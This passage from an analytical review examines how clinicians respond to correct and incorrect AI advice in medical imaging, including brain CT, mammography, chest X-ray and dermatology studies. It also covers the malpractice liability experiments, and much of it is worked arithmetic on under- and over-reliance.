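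Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more. Nicolson and colleagues take this to mean that clinicians knew when explanations were helping them, unlike the radiologists in the prostate study, whose ratings did not match their results. This interpretation may be too generous, because the researchers tested 47 possible predictors of improvement and found three that were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. Two of the three were also nearly identical questions. And because the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, anyone the explanations persuaded to follow it would have improved, whether or not they understood anything better.

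The published figures suggest that a simpler measure, the clinician's average error before the explanations appeared, predicts improvement, though it was not among the 47 predictors. The standard deviation of clinicians' average errors fell from 6.6 to 4.2 days once they had explanations. Given how much individual errors changed, this is possible only if those with the largest errors improved most. The implied correlation between initial error and change in error is about −0.8. Clinicians who had been ignoring a good model had the most room to improve, and those who already copied it had little. Some of this pattern will be regression to the mean.

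Differences between individuals are easy to overstate when each person reads only a few images. In their 2021 experiment, Gaube and colleagues showed each radiologist only two wrong suggestions. They called the 28% who recognised neither as wrong "susceptible" and the 28% who recognised both "critical". If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each suggestion, 25% would reject neither and 25% would reject both. Most of the split could therefore be luck, which would also explain why none of the traits they measured predicted who was susceptible.

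Larger studies suggest that some differences are real. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists differed in how much they gained from a model's probabilities, even after adjusting for chance. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed a hospital system where the tool for pulmonary embolism showed a heat map with each clot it flagged. After five years, some radiologists still rejected half of these flags, while others accepted nearly all. How often they agreed with the tool was not clearly related to their experience. A radiologist who reads about ten of these scans a month sees few flagged clots, so chance will have widened the spread here too.

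The hospital data also show that two people can agree with a tool equally often for different reasons. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the tool's alerts. Radiologists who checked 8% of alerts this way and those who checked 45% both accepted 81% of the flagged clots, while those who checked 26% accepted 91%. The researchers suggest that the 8% group mostly bypassed the tool and the 45% group checked it closely. An explanation could have influenced only the radiologists who looked at it.

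### Combining the two designs

Prinster and colleagues controlled which advice was wrong, so they could measure how people responded to errors. But they did not test advice without explanations or record what each physician thought beforehand. Nicolson and colleagues did both, but they tested one kind of explanation on ten people and did not vary whether the model was right.

Together, the ultrasound and chest X-ray studies indicate that the model's prediction accounts for most of the reduction in error, and that the explanation mainly changes how readily people accept the prediction. In the ultrasound study, the model's estimate accounted for 85% of the total reduction in error. In the chest X-ray experiment, physicians accepted advice faster when boxes marked regions of the image, whether the advice was right or wrong. Neither study found that an explanation made people clearly better at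 recognising when the model was wrong, although both were too small to rule out a modest improvement.

Together, the two studies also show why the average effect of "explanations" is not very informative. The effect depends on the kind of explanation, which only Prinster and colleagues varied, and on the person, which only Nicolson and colleagues could examine, because they tested the same people with and without explanations. We would therefore expect mixed results across studies. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance: five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline.

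This conclusion rests on comparing different tasks and professions. A sonographer guessing an age by eye has good reason to defer to a model, while a radiologist reading a chest X-ray can rely on years of training. A more direct test would record each radiologist's first reading, then show plain advice, a box or an example image at random, with some of the advice wrong. Each radiologist would need to read enough cases of every kind to distinguish individual differences from chance. None of these studies did all of this, but an experiment on brain CT, described in the next section, compared annotated advice with plain advice.

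## Brain haemorrhage on CT: advice rejected and advice followed

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which readers of head CT scans had to decide whether each patient had an intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). The trial compared advice with an explanation to the same advice without one, a comparison that Prinster and colleagues did not make. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026.

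The 125 participants came from ten countries. Fifty were radiologists, and the other 75, whom the researchers call novices, were doctors from other specialties and medical trainees. Each participant read the same 50 cases in three separate sessions: once unaided, once with a plain prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. They rated their confidence each time and, when they had advice, its usefulness. According to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the published trial, the advice was right in 80% of cases, which would mean 40 cases with right advice and ten with wrong advice for each reader.

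This study had two advantages over the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues. It had more than ten times as many readers, and the order was random, so practice should not favour the annotated advice.

### Annotated advice against no advice

When the annotated advice was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without any advice (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). The gain in percentage points depends on how accurate the reader is without advice. Accuracy would rise from 70% to 81%, from 80% to 88%, or from 90% to 94%.

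The ratio covers only cases where the advice is right, so it overstates the software's overall benefit to a reader. For the reader who goes from 80% to 88%, right advice in 80 of 100 cases adds about 6.4 correct answers. Wrong advice in the other 20 would cancel that gain if it lowered accuracy in those cases by 32 points, to 48%.

Correct annotated advice also made readers slightly more confident than they were unaided (coefficient 0.15, interval 0.09 to 0.22). It saved them 1.8 seconds per scan, though this could be chance. Even 3.8 seconds, the upper end of the interval for this saving, would save only about three minutes over 50 scans.

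### Annotated advice against plain advice

None of those figures separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. If plain advice had also multiplied the odds by 1.84, the annotations would have added nothing to accuracy, and the comparison with unaided reading can't rule that out. Yesil's only figure comparing annotated with plain advice is for usefulness, which readers rated 0.12 higher with annotations (0.04 to 0.20). This difference is small, and in the prostate studies radiologists' ratings did not reliably predict which explanations helped them.

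Gaube and colleagues report that annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly in difficult cases with a haemorrhage. This makes sense because a mark can direct a reader to a small bleed, much as boxes helped physicians find a hiatus hernia or a broken rib in the chest X-ray experiment. When the software correctly predicts no bleeding, it presumably has nothing to mark, so annotated and plain advice would be nearly the same.

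The same reasoning suggests that annotations protect against only some wrong advice. A mark shows the reader what to check when the software mistakes a harmless calcium deposit for blood, but a missed bleed has no mark, so the reader still has to search the whole scan.

### Radiologists and novices

Both groups had trouble relying on the advice appropriately. Novices were especially likely to find annotated advice more useful than plain advice. This fits the earlier chest X-ray experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, in which annotations clearly improved the accuracy of non-radiologists but not of radiologists.

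The radiologists in the brain CT trial were probably not very senior. Participants averaged 28.5 years old, so even if the novices averaged only 24, the radiologists would have averaged about 35. This matters because experience seems to protect people from wrong advice. In the studies covered by *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, experts and more self-confident people followed wrong advice less often.

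The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the difference can be. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of correct grades fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Even the most experienced group was therefore below the 48% at which, in the example above, wrong advice cancels the benefit of right advice. But BI-RADS has several grades, so a mammogram is easier to get wrong than a yes-or-no question.

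### Where readers look

The brain CT trial also included an eye-tracking arm and a think-aloud arm, both in Germany. These methods can distinguish causes of under-reliance that look the same in the final answers. One reader may reject a correct mark without looking at the spot, and needs a reason to look. Another may study the spot but decide that the bright area is calcium, and needs help with the diagnosis. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues similarly for recording gaze, because whether people adopt advice does not show whether they went back to the image to check it.

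An intensive care experiment shows why this is worth measuring. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), 19 physicians made prescribing decisions before and after seeing a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with four types of explanation. They looked at unsafe recommendations considerably more than at safe ones, so they had apparently noticed something was wrong. But they did not look appreciably more at any of the explanations when the recommendation was unsafe. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were also did not match how much attention they had paid to them, which is another reason to give little weight to the 0.12 difference in the brain CT trial.

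### Did under-reliance do more harm?

Gaube and colleagues' main claim is that readers lost more by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. Chen and colleagues found the same imbalance in prostate MRI, where radiologists seldom switched to the model's answer. Whether the claim holds elsewhere depends on simple arithmetic.

Suppose readers reject 10% of correct advice and follow 30% of wrong advice. Wrong advice is then three times as likely to lead to an error as correct advice. But when 80% of the advice is right, there is four times as much correct advice to reject:

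errors from under-reliance = 80% × 10% = 8 per 100 cases

errors from over-reliance = 20% × 30% = 6 per 100 cases

So under-reliance causes more errors in total than over-reliance, even though these readers handle correct advice much better than wrong advice. The next table keeps their habits the same and changes only how often the model is right.

| Model's accuracy | Errors from under-reliance | Errors from over-reliance | Readers' accuracy |
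|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 12 | 82% |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 85% |
| 80% | 8 | 6 | 86% |
| 90% | 9 | 3 | 88% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 1.5 | 89% |

With these habits, under-reliance causes more errors than over-reliance once the model is right more than 75% of the time. But readers would do better to follow the model every time only if it were right more than 87.5% of the time. At 80%, for example, they overrule it in 22 of 100 cases and are right to do so in 14 of them, so always accepting its advice would lower their accuracy from 86% to 80%.

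A large under-reliance total may not show that the advice influenced anyone. Yesil defines under-reliance as a final decision that conflicts with correct advice. For a yes-or-no question, that includes every error a reader makes when the advice is right. In 50 cases, a reader who never looked at the advice and was right about 80% of scans would make eight errors where the advice was right and two where it was wrong. This reader would appear to make four times as many errors from under-reliance as from over-reliance.

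The crossover design allows a fairer count because every reader also read the same scan unaided. Researchers can count the scans that a reader got wrong alone and still got wrong with correct advice, and compare that number with the scans the reader got right alone but wrong with bad advice. The count is still somewhat noisy, because people sometimes give a different answer to the same scan in a later session without any prompting.

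The two errors also differ in the harm they do. A reader who rejects correct advice usually keeps a mistake they would have made anyway, so the patient is no worse off than without the software, whereas a reader who follows wrong advice gives up a correct diagnosis. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool should compare the errors it corrects with the errors it introduces. The balance between under- and over-reliance is more useful after the purchase, for deciding what to teach users.

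### When the model gets worse

The mammogram results show how much the mix of right and wrong advice matters. In the 40 cases after the opening run, 70% of suggestions were right. The table applies each group's error rates to that mix and then to the mix in the brain CT trial, where 80% of suggestions were right.

| Errors per 100 mammograms | 70% right: under-reliance | 70% right: over-reliance | 80% right: under-reliance | 80% right: over-reliance |
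|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 14 | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Moderately experienced | 13 | 23 | 15 | 15 |
| Very experienced | 12 | 16 | 14 | 11 |

With 70% right, over-reliance is the larger problem for everyone. With 80% right, the two are about equal for the less experienced groups, and under-reliance is larger for the most experienced. The radiologists' behaviour is identical in both halves of the table. (Some of the errors after wrong suggestions were probably the readers' own, which would make the true cost of over-reliance lower.)

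People might change their behaviour as a model gets worse, but they may not do so fast enough. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers cut the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of the 48 volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

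The same physicians seem to have both rejected correct advice and followed wrong advice. At the start they were wrong in about 19 of 100 cases and the AI in only ten, so at least nine of their errors came after correct advice. In the last block all the advice was wrong, so all their errors came after wrong advice. They did not reliably override the AI, as Neely emphasises, but they must have rejected most of its advice in that block, because following it every time would have scored zero. The last block also had deliberately mismatched audio and visual cues, which would have made the task confusing regardless of the advice.

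AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* reports on a study in which radiologists alone detected brain haemorrhages better than the AI alone, and using the AI improved neither their performance nor their reporting speed. If a radiologist in such a department disagrees with the AI and has no other evidence, the radiologist's first reading is more likely to be right.

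### Missed bleeds and false alarms

So far each error has counted the same, but a missed haemorrhage is usually far worse than a false alarm. Rejecting correct advice and accepting wrong advice can each cause either error. For example, a reader can miss a haemorrhage by rejecting a correct warning or by accepting a wrong all-clear.

Suppose the eight errors from under-reliance in the first example are two missed bleeds and six false alarms, and the six from over-reliance are four missed bleeds and two false alarms. If a missed bleed is ten times as bad as a false alarm, under-reliance causes 2 × 10 + 6 = 26 units of harm and over-reliance causes 4 × 10 + 2 = 42, so under-reliance does less harm even though it leads to more errors.

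This weighting may well strengthen the claim about under-reliance in the brain CT trial. Yesil reports that clinicians often second-guessed correct advice on difficult cases and missed subtle haemorrhages as a result. Doctors would have to set the weights, as with the threshold for a suspected ovarian tumour.

The balance between extra cases found and extra false alarms also depends on how common the disease is. Novak (2026) tested qER, a commercial tool that lists suspected abnormalities on head CT scans and marks their location. Thirty readers, half of them emergency clinicians, assessed 150 scans, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with the tool. Their sensitivity for critical abnormalities rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, and their specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. Almost two thirds of the scans were abnormal, so with the tool the average reader found about seven more abnormal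 scans and raised three more false alarms. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 had a critical abnormality, the same changes would mean about seven more patients found and 50 more false alarms. That ratio is much worse, though most hospitals would probably accept it for a life-threatening condition.

### Over 300 clinicians in six settings

In *Calibrating Reliance*, presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini also concluded that clinicians use AI advice too little. The paper pools six experiments in which a total of 314 participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. For the most part, the advice was simulated and right about 80% of the time.

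On average, advice improved accuracy by 3.5 percentage points according to the paper's results, although its abstract gives the gain as two points. The paper's other main finding is that appropriate reliance was only 28%, well under half. This sounds as if clinicians usually made the wrong choice about whether to follow the AI, but the score does not measure that. It is roughly:

appropriate reliance = (disagreements settled correctly + agreements in which confidence moved the right way) ÷ all cases

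When the clinician and the AI agree, the case counts only if the clinician becomes more confident in a right answer, or becomes less confident in a wrong answer or corrects it. The AI contradicted the clinician's first opinion in 27% of cases. A clinician who resolved all of those disagreements correctly, and whose answers and confidence did not change in the other cases, would score 27%. That is "poor" on the scale Cabitza and colleagues propose, even though this clinician would have made no reliance errors.

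Their other results are easier to interpret. They report how strongly clinicians tended to reject correct advice and follow wrong advice, as log-odds ratios. Converted into approximate percentages of the disagreements and rounded to the nearest five, these are:

| Setting | Rejected correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI (12 radiologists) | 85% | 10% |
| Spinal X-rays (7 orthopaedic specialists) | 20% | 10% |
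| Heart tracings, or ECGs (21 clinicians) | 55% | 20% |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 60% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation of the small bowel | 65% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, severity of colitis | 70% | 25% |

In five of the six settings, clinicians rejected more than half of the correct advice that contradicted them, and in all six they followed no more than about a quarter of the wrong advice. The radiologists who read knee scans were the least willing to change their answers, and their accuracy improved by only about one point. They followed correct advice only slightly more often than wrong advice (about 15% against 10%), which suggests that they mostly kept their first answer regardless of the AI's.

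The spinal X-rays are the exception, but that result is based on only a handful of disagreements, because seven people read 12 images each. In that setting and in the colitis study, the AI was less accurate than the average participant, so it was sensible to reject most contradictory advice, even though doing so produces many errors that count as under-reliance.

### Reducing one error without increasing the other

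Participants may have resisted the advice partly because they had to give a provisional answer before seeing it. Cabitza (2023) lists whether to require this among the choices that designers of such systems face. The six experiments all required it, as did the prostate radiologists' first experiment. People who have just written down a diagnosis may be reluctant to abandon it, so these experiments may show more under-reliance than would occur in a hospital whose software displayed the result from the start.

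Asking people for their own answer first is also a common proposal for preventing over-reliance, but it did not improve performance in the study of heart sounds. In the last block, when the advice was always wrong, physicians who had formed their own view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Kokje, in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested related measures on people comparing photographs of faces. Delaying the advice, or showing it only in some cases, reduced over-reliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often.

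Whether such a trade is worthwhile again depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a delay reduces the share of wrong advice that readers follow from 30% to 20%, but raises the share of correct advice they reject from 10% to 15%. Total errors then rise from 14 to 16 per 100 cases if the model is right 80% of the time, but fall from 18 to 17 if it is right 60% of the time.

Annotations would be a better remedy if they made correct advice more convincing without doing the same for wrong advice. With a good model, they could make wrong advice a fair amount more convincing and still reduce errors overall. If the model were 80% accurate and annotations reduced the rejection of correct advice from 10% to 8%, they would prevent 1.6 errors per 100 cases. Readers would have to follow 38% of wrong advice instead of 30% to cancel that gain.

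## Lung cancer on chest radiographs: the effect of wrong results

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong AI results affect radiologists looking for lung cancer on chest X-rays. As in the brain CT trial, every reader saw the same images with and without AI. The researchers also varied whether the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, where a lawyer could later find it.

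### An AI with planted errors

Six radiologists from one US hospital, with one to 14 years' experience, read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. For each X-ray, they said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had biopsy-confirmed lung cancer, and the other half had no nodules on CT.

In the first session the radiologists worked alone. In the other three they thought they were testing a different AI program each time, but there was no program. A radiologist on the research team had chosen the results, which were the same in all three sessions. They were correct for 78 X-rays, but wrongly "abnormal" for eight patients without cancer and wrongly "normal" for four patients with it. In one session the radiologists believed that the results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the researchers would delete them. In the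 last session they also believed that the results would stay on file, and a box marked the suspicious area whenever the result was "abnormal".

| | Cancers missed after a wrong "normal" (4 X-rays) | False alarms after a wrong "abnormal" (8 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, same X-rays | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

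The wrong results almost certainly caused most of these extra errors. Practice with the images should have made the radiologists better, and they did become more accurate on the X-rays with correct results. The mammogram experiment with hand-drawn heat maps had no unaided readings for comparison.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The researchers left out one radiologist, who had guessed that the study might be about the readers' behaviour. With five radiologists and four X-rays, each percentage for missed cancers comes from 20 readings. The 2.7% is an estimate from a statistical model and corresponds to at most one missed cancer, while the 33.0% corresponds to about seven.

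### Why the box seemed to help

Of the three sessions with AI results, the one with boxes had the fewest missed cancers, but the boxes can't have helped the radiologists directly. A box appeared only when the result was "abnormal", so the four cancers with a wrong "normal" looked the same as in the other sessions. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort and left them more attention for the rest. That is possible, but the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the images for the fourth time and may have become warier of AI. These explanations can't be separated with this study design.

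The comparison between kept and deleted results is fairer, because three radiologists had the "kept" session first and two had the "deleted" session first. But the differences are only about one reading in 20 for missed cancers and two in 40 for false alarms. The researchers report statistical significance for the difference in false alarms (p = 0.03) and for the box's effect on missed cancers (p = 0.04), which was a change of two or three readings. By a simple paired test, if three readings changed, all in the same direction, chance would produce a result that lopsided a quarter of the time. Both findings are better treated as ideas to test in a larger study.

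The radiologists also faced no real lawsuit, so the effect of a permanent record could be larger in a hospital.

### From the experiment to an ordinary clinic

Without any AI, the radiologists wanted a CT scan for about half of the eight healthy patients. They had only a frontal view and no history, they believed that the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75, and an unnecessary scan had no real consequences. Scans are much rarer in routine practice. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) followed 93,326 chest X-rays that doctors in English primary care had requested, and only about 3% led to a CT scan within two weeks. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a false alarm when the radiologist is already unsure. The effect may be smaller when an X-ray looks plainly normal.

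The four cancers, by contrast, were unusually easy to see. In a Japanese screening programme described in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026), the first of two readers detected only 59.3% of the abnormalities under study. Bernstein and colleagues argue that easy cancers made their estimates conservative, since a wrong result should be less likely to change a radiologist's mind about an obvious tumour. But if readers already miss 40% of cancers, a wrong all-clear can cause further misses only among the other 60%. Bernstein and colleagues cite an older mammogram experiment by Alberdi and colleagues in which readers found 46% of the cancers without software and 21% with a wrong all-clear. That drop of 25 points is within the range of 18 to 30 points in the chest X-ray experiment, although the mammogram cancers were much harder to see.

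The planted results were wrong for 12 of 90 X-rays (13%), which is realistic. They imply a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 82%. Having cancer in half of the X-rays is not realistic, and it changes how far a radiologist should believe an alarm. Two rates describe this:

false discovery rate = wrong alarms ÷ all alarms

false omission rate = wrong all-clears ÷ all all-clears

The share of positive results that are wrong is 100% minus the positive predictive value, and the share of negative results that are wrong is 100% minus the negative predictive value. In the English trial, doctors diagnosed lung cancer after 0.6% of X-rays. The table compares the experiment with 10,000 X-rays with lung cancer at that rate, read by software with the same sensitivity and specificity.

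| | Experiment (90 X-rays) | Primary care (10,000 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| Right alarms | 41 | 55 |
| Wrong alarms | 8 | 1,767 |
| Right all-clears | 37 | 8,173 |
| Wrong all-clears | 4 | 5 |
| False discovery rate | 16% | 97% |
| False omission rate | 10% | 0.06% |

A radiologist who accepted every alarm in the experiment would have been right 84% of the time, so accepting them was sensible. In primary care, a radiologist who did the same would be right 3% of the time. Radiologists there would surely learn to dismiss most alarms instead of continuing to accept four out of every five false ones.

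Wrong all-clears would be rare. If they raised the share of missed cancers by 18 to 30 percentage points, as in the experiment, radiologists would miss one or two more cancers per 10,000 X-rays. The 55 correct alarms would make up for that if they helped radiologists find just two cancers they would otherwise have missed.

### How jurors judge a missed finding

A radiologist who overrules an alarm may also think about having to defend the decision later. About a third of the teleradiologists in Del Gaizo's survey felt legally vulnerable when they did so. According to *Radiologist burnout* (2026), some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images.

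Bernstein, Baird and colleagues tested whether this worry is justified in an experiment that the journal *NEJM AI* published in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. Each read about a radiologist whom a patient or family was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the story. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist:

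| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; jurors told its false omission rate was 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; jurors told its false discovery rate was 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for overruling a correct AI alarm than for missing the same finding without AI. When the AI had also missed the finding, they judged the radiologist no less harshly than when no AI was used, unless they were also told how rarely the AI's all-clears were wrong. These results support the 2023 assumption by Bernstein and colleagues that agreeing with an AI on record is the safe choice, but only when the AI raises an alarm.

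Error rates clearly helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case. In the lung cancer case, they lowered the share of verdicts against the radiologist by only six or seven percentage points. By a rough calculation, both differences could be due to chance, with about 136 jurors per version.

It is also odd that a false discovery rate of 50% was such a good defence in the brain bleed case, because when half of the alarms are real, there is good reason to take each one seriously. Bernstein told Brown University that people often think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect," so jurors may have responded less to the number than to the reminder that software makes mistakes.

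Lawyers could choose between very different error rates for the same product. As the previous table shows, the same sensitivity and specificity can give a false discovery rate of 16% or 97%, depending on how many patients are ill. The rate also depends on what counts as a correct alarm. In *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program* (2025), software flagged 272 of 779 CT scans. Experts judged 136 of those to be negative, a false discovery rate of 50%, and 11 of the 507 scans it did not flag to be positive, a false omission rate of 2.2%. Only nine of the 790 people screened had lung cancer, so at least 97% of the alarms were false if only cancer counts.

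### Pressure to do more tests

Patients have no reason to sue when a radiologist dismisses a false alarm, so jurors hear about the rare dismissed alarm that was correct and never about the hundreds that were wrong. A radiologist who mainly wanted to avoid lawsuits would accept nearly every alarm, and patients would have more unnecessary scans.

Patients' attitudes add to this pressure. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine getting the results of a lung screening CT. When the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI, average agreement with the radiologist was 4.0 on a six-point scale, compared with about 4.6 when the two agreed or there was no AI. The share who would have followed the radiologist's recommendation fell from 63% to 48%. Neither measure fell like this when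 the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI. A good explanation might soften the reaction, but the experiment did not test this. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2025), 90.5% of patients said that a doctor who disagrees with an AI should explain why.

Doctors judge each other in a similar way, at least outside radiology. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) described a patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The participants included 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the physicians rated a colleague who accepted its advice at 6.0 out of 7 for reasonableness, and one who rejected it at 5.3. When it recommended an unusual dose, they rated accepting and rejecting its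 advice as about equally reasonable. This suggests that doctors are most exposed to liability when they go against both the AI and normal practice.

A follow-up to the juror experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), tested a possible remedy. All 282 participants read that an AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without AI. The lower figure is close to the one for no AI in the first experiment. The jurors may have been impressed by the independent opinion or just by the second look. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether two readings would also help a radiologist when the AI misses the finding.

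This remedy could have a medical cost, because radiologists who have already committed themselves to a diagnosis may reject more correct alarms.

These participants read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, so the percentages are weak evidence of how actual juries would decide. The worry may also fade with use. In interviews for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026), some radiologists in England's National Health Service (NHS) were wary of disagreeing with a chest X-ray tool at first but soon became comfortable overriding it.

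### Disagreements over real patients

The trial by Woznitza and colleagues shows how often such disagreements arise. It tested, at five NHS trusts, whether moving X-rays flagged by an AI to the front of the queue would speed up lung cancer diagnosis. It did not. The median time to diagnosis was 44 days with the reordering and 46 without. The people reporting the X-rays could see the AI's output in both cases, so the trial can't show what difference the output itself made.

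The AI and the written report disagreed about at least one finding on 30.3% of the X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, but that figure includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.) Most of the 4,994 were minor matters for the patient's own doctor.

Among the 558 patients with lung cancer, the time to diagnosis depended on who had called the X-ray abnormal:

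| Who called the X-ray abnormal | Patients with lung cancer | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 450 | 38 days |
| Only the AI | 53 | 106 days |
| Only the radiologist or radiographer | 22 | 50 days |
| Neither | 33 | 177 days |

The 53 patients in the second row resemble the plaintiffs in the juror experiment, because an AI flagged their X-rays, a person reported them as normal, and cancer was found months later. But perhaps only a few of these reports were mistakes. The AI looked for 29 kinds of finding, so it may have flagged an enlarged heart in a patient whose tumour was invisible. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite errors by the people who wrote the reports. Overruling the AI also doesn't explain the whole delay, because faint tumours are both easier to dismiss and slower to diagnose.

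Disagreement is even more common on CT, which shows many small nodules. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026) compared an FDA-cleared tool with radiologists' reports on 650 scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The tool and the reports differed on 84% of scans, and on 52% they differed about a nodule that could affect treatment or follow-up. A senior radiologist who reviewed the differences agreed with the original report in all but two cases.

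The method may explain part of this very one-sided result. The reviewer could see which opinion came from a colleague and which from the software, and the study did not check which opinion was right about cancer. The 52% may also be too high. The paper gives a solid nodule of at least 6 mm as an example of one that matters, but one of its examples of a serious miss by the AI is a 2 mm nodule.

Whether a disagreement counts as an error can depend on which year's guidelines are used. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* (2026), software missed or under-rated lesions on 29 of 990 CT scans. All 29 counted as negative when the researchers applied criteria from 2025.

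Unlike these studies, a randomised trial by Hwang and colleagues in Seoul compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. According to AuntMinnie, the trial included 911 healthy adults who had chosen to have a lung CT as part of a check-up. Radiologists found nodules that needed closer attention in 16.9% of people with the AI and 10.3% without it, and recommended follow-up scans for 15.3% and 7.4%, respectively. Reading times did not clearly differ. Nobody in either group was diagnosed with lung cancer in about seven months. Small nodules can take longer than that to prove harmful, so the trial can't show whether the extra scans will find cancers early or only follow up more false alarms.

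## Explanations written in sentences

A language model can explain a diagnosis in words, as a colleague might, rather than with a box or a heat map. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of skin to compare written reasons with heat maps, similar images and no explanation. None of the radiology experiments described so far made this comparison. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, but the figures below come from the preprint.

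### Written reasons against a bare prediction

The participants included 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience. Each physician looked at 12 photographs and typed up to three possible diagnoses, starting with the most likely. Ten of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including eczema and Lyme disease, that doctors tend to recognise less well on dark skin.

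All the physicians saw a model's prediction and its confidence. The first group saw nothing else, the second also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, the third saw three similar images with the same diagnosis, and the fourth saw a few bullet points written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles images and text. The researchers chose photographs so that about 79% of the predictions would be right, which made the model look much more accurate than it was. On the full set of test images, its average accuracy across the four main conditions was 48%.

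The physicians had only a photograph, with no patient history or examination. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and their three diagnoses included the right one 16.1% of the time. The model's advice raised these figures to about 33% and 60%.

| Shown with the prediction | Gain, first diagnosis right | Gain, any of three right |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 25.8 points | 45.0 points |
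| Heat map | 21.6 points | 48.8 points |
| Similar images | 21.0 points | 43.8 points |
| Written reasons | 17.7 points | 36.9 points |

In the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe writes that clinicians "performed best" with the prediction alone. That matches the averages for the first diagnosis, but when any of the three diagnoses could count, the group with heat maps gained most.

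The eight-point gap between the bare prediction and written reasons could also be due to chance. Its p-value is 0.268 in the preprint's text and 0.205 in a table. The published interval, from 21 points worse with written reasons to four points better, is consistent with the second figure. By a rough calculation, a study would need about five times as many physicians to have a good chance of confirming a gap this size. Written reasons came last on both measures, so nothing suggests that they helped, but the results don't establish that physicians do better without explanations.

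The physicians lost far more by not following the model. Copying every prediction would have made them right about 79% of the time, but they were right 33% of the time. They must have ranked the model's correct predictions first only about 40% of the time. Many evidently listed them second or third, which would explain why the second measure rose so much more than the first.

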